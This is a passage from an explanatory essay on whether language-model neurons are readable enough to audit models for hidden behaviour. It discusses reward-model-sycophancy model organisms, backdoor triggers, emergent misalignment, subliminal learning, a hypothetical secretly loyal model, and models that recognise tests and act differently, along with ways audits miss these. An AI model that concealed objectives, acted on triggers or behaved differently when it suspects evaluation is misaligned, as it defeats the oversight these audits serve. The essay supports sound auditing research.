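The newer figure also depends on which of a neuron's weaker activations the auditor counts. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds most strongly to the Titanic. Its weaker activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period, so an auditor could reasonably say it has one function or three. Some of its other activations looked unrelated until he noticed that the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it only used the preceding text. Cammarata discusses these problems at length and says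 the percentage is only a rough indication. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that models are readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes the company as backed by Anthropic. An independent repeat of the audit would be very useful, especially because the number involves so much judgement.

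The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), counts a neuron's jobs more systematically. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output. They grouped the results into "modes", each with its own computational function. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model they studied, most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title suggests.

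Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the stream instead of what activates it. They did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and their main tool was the J-lens, a method introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of the calculation. A researcher nudges the stream at some layer, records how the model's final layer moves, and averages this over many texts to get a matrix $J$. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the final layer into a score for each word in the vocabulary, then

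$$U J \mathbf w$$

lists how much a neuron with output $\mathbf w$ typically raises or lowers the score of each word.

One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B activates for a question about password crackers and for a question about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model toward "John", for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and its automatic description, which covers only what activates it, doesn't mention John.

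Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This would make auditing easier, since an auditor could read neurons from different layers in the same way.

The 1% figure is about what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so a neuron that does unrelated things on different occasions can still pass. Describing a neuron by its output can also hide a distinction that an audit needs. Suppose a model is secretly loyal to some country, and one neuron adds the country's name both when the model answers geography questions and when it gives biased advice. "Adds the country's name" would describe the neuron correctly, but the auditor couldn't tell from its activation whether the model was answering a geography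 question or giving biased advice.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description of a neuron is more convincing if someone can use it to predict the neuron's activations. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

First, they gave a judge model a description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy contrast because most random passages are unrelated to the neuron's topic.

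The second test is harder. It switches a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaces its activations with ones simulated from the description, token by token. Write $L_{\text{off}}$ for the loss with the neuron switched off, $L_{\text{sim}}$ for the loss with simulated activations, and $L_{\text{best}}$ for the loss when as much of the damage as possible has gone. The score is then

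$$\frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{best}}}.$$

If switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement removed 0.008 of that increase, a simulation that removed 0.0058 would score 73%. Tigges and colleagues obtained this score for strong activations. It is a good result for a short English description, because the simulator had to get both the timing and the strength of the activations roughly right. The missing 27% could be harmless noise or a second function that the description leaves out, and we can't tell which from the score.

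In the third test, a model had to write text that would activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture something that drives the neurons, though a text can strongly activate a neuron without including everything the neuron responds to.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features have also tended to do worse than trained classifiers. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and Shone and Dunlap also used them to find behaviours planted in test models. Like SAE features,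 neurons are most useful to an auditor who doesn't have labelled examples.

### A smaller share but a larger number

All of this concerns strong activations, so it matters how much the weak ones contribute to the model's predictions. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token would fall by about 6%.

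inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether this holds for other models. The study took the same 2.9% limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons for every token, and six used experts.

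In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs went up:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
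| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For an auditor, the number of neurons matters more than their share. Someone who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need about 79 hours to read a single token. AI agents could do the reading, but if they failed to understand 3% of those neurons, in line with Cammarata's estimate for a different model, about 8,600 would remain unexplained for every token. Auditors can probably manage this when they are investigating one suspicious answer, but it makes clearing a model much harder.

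The 92.2% figure is also less impressive when we count the whole layer. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. Ranking all the active neurons together brings this down to 12%, which is still a small share.

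A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert nothing but legal text, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai didn't check this in Goodfire's model. The effect may be smaller there because the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

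### Does superposition explain the mixed neurons?

Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong about why neurons looked polysemantic. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition, but Cammarata now thinks this one detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

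He also retracts evidence he helped find. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit that would serve as evidence.

He proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it an arbitrary mixture.

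His best evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as all cars, instead of combining unrelated ones. If a shortage of neurons caused this mixing of unrelated concepts, the smaller versions should have had the most of it.

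That is a serious problem for superposition as an account of InceptionV1. It is less decisive for language models, which must handle many more concepts than an image classifier. Explanations like the V shape are also easy to find afterwards, since almost any two things have something in common. A better test would state the shared property first and then check it on new inputs, such as other V-shaped objects. Tigges and colleagues come closer to this in their tests, because they use each description to make predictions.

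Mixed neurons are not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a network stores no more features than it has neurons, but in directions that don't line up with the neurons, like the units for $a+w$ and $a-w$ in the age-and-width example. The network could also represent features nonlinearly, or build its representations without separate features.

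Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least for well-trained models that are close to full capacity. She expects this partly because having superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and partly because the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 459,000 neurons all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, or about 112 neurons for each number. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's MLP layers into components, which found fewer active components than there are neurons. We would expect it to find more components than neurons if the layers were packing extra features into their neurons.

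In her view, SAEs could still be the right tool for the stream even if nobody needs them for the neurons. This would also fit Arora and colleagues' results, in which neurons did as well as SAE features but the raw values in the MLP output did much worse.

### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Several researchers think the Goodfire results change little. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* quotes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

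Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. Most of what a network does depends on how its neurons combine, and Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is still an open question. Two models could both have readable neurons for a certain country, for trade and for favourable wording, even if only one model is loyal to that country. In the loyal model, the country neuron would strongly drive the favourable-wording neuron, and in the other it wouldn't. An auditor who read only the neurons' descriptions would find the same list in both.

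An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would have to trace the connections between neurons, and there are many even for subject-verb agreement, which is presumably simpler. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons for agreement and needed about 100,000 connections between them to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

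Shone and Dunlap found something similar with facts, which they conclude are distributed but readable. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This is encouraging, but it means an auditor needs to understand groups of neurons rather than single neurons. Ebitz and Hayden would recognise this from neuroscience, where individual cells can be meaningful even though the answer to a question depends on the population.

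testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests a simple standard for such explanations, which is that they should tell us more about the model's behaviour than we would learn from reading the prompt. The Dallas circuit passes, because the prompt doesn't show whether the model goes through Texas or has simply memorised the answer. A neuron whose description is "Colorado", activating on a text about Colorado, does not. The post also asks which texts Goodfire's conclusions rest on, since a description may fail on unfamiliar ones.

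### What is left for disentangling objectives

If these studies are broadly right, a network can develop readable units without a disentangling penalty. Its architecture would favour particular axes, through a nonlinearity that acts much like the diagonal posterior in a β-VAE. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs have strengthened this effect, because gated neurons and experts both make sparse activations easier to learn. Cammarata likewise describes the readability of newer image models as a side effect of changes made for another purpose.

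This supports the claim that systems that learn well may develop readable units. The macaque study adds little support, because the networks trained without the penalty matched the monkeys' neurons less well. The evidence for readable neurons in language models comes from the models themselves and doesn't depend on the macaque recordings.

Neurons also have practical advantages over SAE features. They require no second training run, so they don't vary with that run's random seed, and using them introduces no reconstruction error that could conceal something. Arora and colleagues therefore ask that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE compare it with the model's own neurons, a comparison mostly missing from recent work on circuits.

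The strongest remaining case for a disentangling method is in the residual stream. It carries everything that passes from one layer to the next, including the output of the attention layers, which have no MLP neurons to read. The stream has almost no privileged basis, and if Linsefors is right, it is also where the model compresses its features most. An auditor can check which neurons wrote to the stream at some point in a conversation, but to read what the stream itself is carrying, she still needs another method to supply the axes.

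## Describing a unit when its inputs cannot be controlled

Researchers usually describe a unit in a language model by running a large collection of text through the model, picking out the passages that activate the unit most, and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the shared pattern can depend on the collection. They gave BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, sentences from four sources: Wikipedia, a corpus of books, questions from the website Quora, and a test set that pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

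Their example is a unit in BERT called neuron 221. The sentences from any one source that activated it most seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme changed from source to source. Someone who looked at only one source would have found a simple description and had no reason to doubt it. All four sources were ordinary English, and BERT had been trained on two of them.

### Where the illusion comes from

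Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the sources, which each cover a small part of the range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input. BERT tends to place sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything.

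An invented example with embeddings of two numbers shows how this works. The unit is the first number:

| Source | Topic | Embedding | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Battles | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | (1, 4) | 1 |
| Encyclopedia | Chemistry | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Questions | Dieting | (2, −2) | 2 |
| Questions | Travel | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Questions | Programming | (−1, −1) | −1 |

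A researcher using the encyclopedia would call this a battle unit, and one using the questions would call it a dieting unit. Changing the axes doesn't resolve the disagreement, because along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) the top topics are rivers in the encyclopedia and travel in the questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of BERT's activations. This is a problem for SAEs, whose features are also directions.

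A third cause is that the people labelling units readily find themes in ten sentences, even where there are none. Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem in 2009 when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that several popular methods, including SAEs, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit rival hypotheses. For a neuron labelled "diplomacy", a rival might be "names of countries" or "formal prose", and the auditor would need texts for which these descriptions predict different activations.

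### Do the 2026 descriptions escape it?

Shone and Dunlap list the BERT result among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. That reason may be weaker than it looked, because the "neurons" in the BERT study were single numbers in the residual stream. The 2026 studies examined hidden units of MLP layers, which, unlike the residual stream, have a privileged basis.

Researchers now also test whether a description predicts a unit's activations on other passages, which fitting a theme to ten sentences does not show. Shone and Dunlap describe what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and the direction it adds is the same whatever text the model is processing.

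But the choice of text still matters. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the values at those percentiles depend on the corpus. A neuron that passes its upper threshold on 3% of web text might pass it on 30% of tax rulings, and a describer who saw only web text would have missed many of those strong activations. inneratom-ai found a similar dependence in two mixture-of-experts models, where neurons looked selective largely because of which tokens reached them.

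Broadening a failed description can make it fit the examples that contradicted it, as with the V shape that cats and cars may share. If "battles" fails on the Quora questions, "struggle" would cover both battles and dieting, but it would need a test on a third source, such as court reports or software manuals. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on multiple datasets, and their four-source design would be easy to repeat on a modern model by writing each description from one source and scoring it on the others.

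### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor checks a description on $n$ inputs and finds no exceptions. If the unit has a second meaning that occurs in a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent random inputs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the sample leaves plausible, the 95% upper bound:

$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

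This bound is 1 in 700 for the 2,100 faces in the macaque study and about 1 in 3.3 billion for Tigges and colleagues' corpus of 10 billion tokens. Even at the lower rate, the second meaning could occur 300 times a day in a service that handled a trillion tokens a day. The true bound is also much weaker, for several reasons.

Tokens in the same document are not independent. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus contains only 10 million separate draws, and the bound is 1 in 3.3 million documents.

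A computer can record a neuron's activation on all 10 billion tokens, but a person or another model has to judge whether the description fits each one. If they examine one token in a million, the effective sample is 10,000 tokens and the bound on the rate of exceptions is about 1 in 3,300. Examining only the strongest activations is a sensible use of effort, but those tokens are not a random sample, so a second meaning that produces moderate activations could be common but go unnoticed.

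The number of neurons matters too. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about the open model Qwen3-8B, counts 442,368 of them in its MLP layers. If every one had a second meaning at exactly the rate $3/n$, about 5% of these meanings, or 22,000, would escape detection. To be 95% confident about all the neurons at once, we can divide the 5% by the number of neurons, which gives

$$p = \frac{\ln(442{,}368/0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{16}{n}.$$

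This correction makes the bound about five times weaker, but that is a modest loss compared with the serious error it avoids. The salmon appeared to have feelings because the analysis left out this kind of correction.

### Text from somewhere else

The largest problem is that the bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. A sample of web pages puts no limit on how often a second meaning occurs in conversations with users, or in the output of tools a model calls. Similarly, 2,100 front-facing portraits put no limit on how a face cell responds to handbags.

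The problem is worse when somebody chooses the input. Suppose a malicious developer has trained a model to favour a certain state whenever its input contains a particular sequence of five unrelated words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $3\times10^{23}$ such sequences. A corpus of 10 billion words contains at most 10 billion of them, so the chance that it includes the trigger by accident is about 3 in 100 trillion, but people who know the trigger can enter it as often as they want.

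In a reply to Goodfire's two publications on readable neurons, testingthewaters names five kinds of text on which it would be useful to see the methods tested:

- prompts containing a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- gibberish, made by stringing random words or phrases together
- glitch tokens and other sequences known to make models behave strangely
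- system prompts, constitutions and similar documents, to which later training may have given special weight
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

For the suspected loyalty, I would start with system prompts and gibberish. System prompts often include who is using the model and for what purpose, and that information could activate a hidden loyalty. Gibberish is less like real user input, but it could help distinguish a unit that responds to names of countries from one that responds to diplomacy, since random text can contain the names without the subject.

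### Searching for the strongest input

Researchers can search for a revealing input instead of waiting for one to turn up. Visual neuroscientists had to take the problem of finding such inputs seriously because they can't show an animal every picture. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) calculate that even a patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels allows about $10^{3,010}$ different images.

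The researchers used the neuron's responses to decide which pictures to show next. They generated the pictures with a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image, starting with 40 random grey textures. A monkey looked at the pictures while the researchers counted the neuron's spikes. They kept the codes of the ten pictures that drew the most spikes, made 30 new codes by mutating and recombining the old ones, and repeated this for up to 250 generations.

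Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments at recording sites in six monkeys, and the pictures became significantly more effective in 45. In 25 experiments, the site's strongest response to an evolved picture differed significantly from its strongest response to a set of ordinary reference images, and the response to the evolved picture was stronger in all but one of those. For one neuron, which preferred monkeys' heads and torsos among 2,550 natural images, the experiments repeatedly produced a picture of a brown object topped by a pinkish region with small dark spots. For another site, the picture resembled a person in a protective mask and gown whom the monkey saw every day, and whom few experimenters would have thought to include in a standard set of test pictures.

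A second team, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and colleagues, published a related method on the same day, 2 May 2019. According to MIT News, they used artificial networks trained on more than a million labelled images as models of the visual system. They fitted the internal activity of one network, AlexNet, to recordings from V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and then generated pictures that the model predicted would strongly activate a chosen site. One of the researchers told MIT News that the models were useful for this whether or not anyone understood how they worked. An auditor does need an explanation of a unit, and finding an input that controls the unit doesn't provide one.

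*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* later used the same recordings to test models on unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary inputs were 640 grey pictures of objects such as cars, chairs and faces on random backgrounds, and the unfamiliar ones were the synthetic pictures. An audit that uses synthesised inputs would do well to follow the same method, fitting the description on ordinary inputs and then checking whether it still predicts the unit's response to artificial ones.

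Tigges and colleagues did something similar with language when they had a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in their corpus. But the model worked from a description of the neuron. If the description was "Colorado", the model presumably wrote about Colorado. Success confirmed that the description was at least partly right, but the model was unlikely to find an unrelated second meaning. The search by Ponce and colleagues started without a description, so it could find things they didn't expect. An auditor could search text the same way by keeping the passages that activate a neuron most, changing some words, and repeating. This would be a better test of whether a description has missed something, although starting from random words might take far longer.

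### Why the strongest input can mislead

A search for the strongest input tends to find only one of the kinds of input that activate a neuron. If the neuron's activation reaches 10 on one kind of passage and 8 on another, a search that keeps only the best quarter of each generation will soon discard the second kind. Repeating the search from different starting points helps to find both, as does penalising inputs that resemble earlier results.

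We also can't learn from the strongest input alone which changes a unit would tolerate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared varied pictures that were expected to still activate a neuron with controls made by changing the neuron's best picture in random directions. The controls were closer to the best picture, pixel by pixel, but on average drove the neurons only 55% as strongly as the varied pictures did. As a group, the neurons therefore tolerated some large changes better than smaller random ones, although the difference was statistically clear in only a minority of individual neurons.

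Some neurons also carry information when they respond weakly. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* searched for the pictures that activated macaque neurons most and those that activated them least. These neurons respond to most pictures to some degree, so a weak response can reveal a preference that the most activating pictures don't show. Similarly, in language models with gated neurons, a strongly negative activation can have its own effect on the output, which a search that only maximises activation would miss.

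Even if we knew every input that strongly activates a unit, the set might be hard to describe. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a visual neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. One hypothesis is that such neurons respond to smaller features that recur in many objects but that people rarely notice. Ponce and colleagues also found that some evolved pictures matched no clear category. We could still use these pictures to predict a neuron's responses, but an auditor who has to explain a finding to a developer or a court would need something easier to state.

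Finally, a unit's most important effects may occur at moderate activations. A neuron could reach its maximum on an absurd list of a state's achievements, yet bias ordinary advice at a fifth of that level. For an audit, the most relevant input is the one where the unit changes an important decision, even if other inputs activate it more strongly.

### When the model recognises a test

Monkeys in these experiments know that something unusual is happening, but nobody suspects a face cell of changing its response to mislead the experimenter. Language models raise a version of this concern because they can represent that an input looks like a test and act on it. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say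 so.

This affects descriptions of units as well as behaviour. A neuron doesn't need any intention of its own to behave differently in tests. Let $s$ be 1 when a request gives the model an opportunity to favour the state and 0 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 when the model takes the request for a test. A neuron could compute

$$h = s(1-t).$$

The neuron would activate only for opportunities that looked real. If an auditor wrote a thousand prompts about trade disputes and the model recognised them all as tests, she would record a thousand zeros and might reasonably conclude that the neuron had nothing to do with the state. A million more prompts in the same style would improve her bound on the neuron's activation in tests, but she would learn nothing about its activation in real use.

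The difficulty is smaller for some units than for others. A neuron that detects the word "Colorado" probably behaves much the same in a test as in real use, and a model is less likely to treat an old newspaper article as a test than a suspiciously convenient offer of power. The auditor has the least reason to assume this consistency for the neurons that matter most for a hidden loyalty. If she can find the units that track whether a situation looks like a test, she can fix them at their values from ordinary use and rerun her prompts, but she also needs a reliable description of those units.

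### What the auditor can do that a neuroscientist cannot

In other respects, an auditor is much better placed than the comparison with macaques suggests. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that we know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour we see. So an auditor can read a neuron's input weights directly. The simple neuron in the earlier "Paris" example had weights (1, 0, −2), so among streams of a given length, the one that excites it most points in exactly that direction. A neuroscientist would have to estimate that direction from noisy recordings. But the auditor doesn't know which texts produce a stream like that.

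The auditor can also record every neuron in the model at once. The face-cell study had 159 neurons and showed each photograph only three to five times. The V4 recordings needed 31 to 51 repetitions of each picture to average out the noise, and the evolution experiments lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the screen. A language model doesn't get tired, and its weights don't change while the auditor is using it.

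Interventions are also easier. An auditor can switch off or artificially activate any neuron, then restore the model to exactly its previous state. An auditor can repeat this for every neuron in the model, which nobody could do in a monkey's brain. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, for example, it replied "I am a smallpox virus."

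The experiment tells us less about any single neuron than its scale suggests. It used one question and very strong pushes, some of them larger than the typical size of the stream. A neuron that produces a virus persona under those conditions may have nothing to do with identity in normal use. *Neuron Persona Library* also reports that, under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the only difference was the batch, the set of requests that the computer processed together. Of 580 clear personas rerun in three different batch layouts, 536 reproduced. A different batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and this can change the model's choice between two words that are almost equally likely. An auditor who needs exact replay therefore has to fix the batch and the software as well as the prompt.

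Replay partially solves the problems of unfamiliar inputs and test recognition. If the developer has kept records of real conversations, and users' privacy can be protected, an auditor can run the same tokens through the same model, including whatever its tools returned, and record every neuron. The model cannot distinguish the replay from the original because the input is identical. The bound also applies to a random sample of these conversations, because they come from the source the auditor cares about. If she checked 10 million of them, would have noticed any exception to her description, and found none, then a second meaning could occur in at most about 1 in 3.3 million conversations during that period, at 95% confidence. A trigger that an attacker had not yet used would still be missing from those records.

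## What audits of language models have found by looking inside

Researchers practise auditing on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. They cannot score an audit of an ordinary model, because they do not know in advance what the auditor should find.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model organism to four teams who knew nothing about its training and asked them to work out what was wrong with it. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when that would leave users worse off. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

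According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of this organism, its training began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, are harmless, but others, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor, are not. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. Marks and colleagues left the other five out of this further training as a test, and the model acted on those too, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

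Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. The successful teams used SAEs alongside behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so we can't tell from the game how much the SAEs contributed.

Later work suggests that this result may have been less significant than it seemed. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues gave the task to auditing agents, which are language models that investigate on their own. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the organism's own training data, but failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents. An auditor would need that data to train such an SAE, and could search it directly instead.

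Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with a new agent and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agent had. Its coverage was incomplete. It had readable features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, which is that reward models have biases.

### Comparing neurons before and after finetuning

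The audits that Shone and Dunlap published in November 2026 use the model's own MLP neurons, so they don't depend on an SAE's training data. They compare an open model with a finetuned version of it, which has been trained further on a smaller dataset. Finetuning starts from the original's weights, so each neuron in the original corresponds to the neuron in the same position in the finetuned version. The units of two SAEs trained from different seeds don't correspond by position.

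Shone and Dunlap looked for three kinds of planted behaviour:

- **Backdoors**, where the model behaves differently if its input contains some trigger.
- **Emergent misalignment**, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Subliminal learning**, where a model picks up a preference from data that appear to have nothing to do with it. For example, a model can come to favour cats after training on lists of numbers.

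Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be a neuron's activations before and after finetuning, on the same prompt. If finetuning has barely changed $\mathbf w$, the list of numbers that the activation multiplies, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream has changed by

$$(h_1-h_0)\,\mathbf w.$$

Suppose a neuron promotes words about cats. When somebody asks for a joke about a barista, its activation is 0.2 in the original model and 1.7 in the finetuned model. The neuron therefore adds $1.5\,\mathbf w$ more after finetuning, even though the request doesn't mention cats. An auditor could sort the neurons by the size of this change and read the descriptions of those that changed most.

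Shone and Dunlap also built methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. These could be especially useful for backdoors, because they don't require guessing the trigger.

The researchers found that neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours, and that finetuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had. A description of a neuron in the original model should therefore still roughly fit it after finetuning. As in the auditing game, the researchers could check the answers because they knew which behaviours had been planted.

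The method needs a suitable original for comparison. A developer has earlier versions of its own model, but ordinary training changes so much between versions that a secret loyalty would be only one of many differences.

### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

Another problem is that finetuning on a narrow topic leaves unusually obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, including some with emergent misalignment and one that had learned to favour cats. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through each organism and its original. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

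$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(\mathbf h_j^{\text{finetuned}} - \mathbf h_j^{\text{original}}\big).$$

These averages revealed the topic of the finetuning, so finetuning had changed the model even where the topic didn't come up. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words closest to the average difference included "culinary". When the researchers took a model trained on risky financial advice, added its average difference back into its activations and asked for a joke, it recommended high-growth stocks. An auditing agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

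The likely cause is that every finetuning example has the same topic, so the model can improve on all of them by learning a constant push towards that topic. Nothing in the training data discourages this push on other text. When the researchers removed the push, the models got worse on the finetuning data and better on unrelated text, as we would expect from overfitting.

A model that had become loyal to a state through ordinary training might not have this push. This weakens the evidence from Shone and Dunlap's audits in particular, because emergent misalignment and subliminal learning were among the behaviours that left these traces.

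The 2025 researchers found that mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data mostly removed the traces, which suggested an easy way to make better practice models, but the method has proved less dependable than it first appeared. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, which earlier comparisons had generally not done. They then tried to detect each quirk with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

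In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Two other changes had a more consistent effect:

- **Planting the quirk during ordinary training.** The researchers altered some of the data from a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. In that stage, the model learns from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read.
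- **Passing the quirk on to another model.** They trained a fresh model of a different design on an organism's answers. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the organisms, but only 16.3% for the models that had learned from them.

SAEs gave so little useful signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. All their models had about a billion parameters and all the quirks were harmless, so the exact figures may not apply to a frontier model. But even when models showed the same quirk equally often, it could be easy or hard to find depending on how they had acquired it, and nobody knows how a model would acquire a real loyalty.

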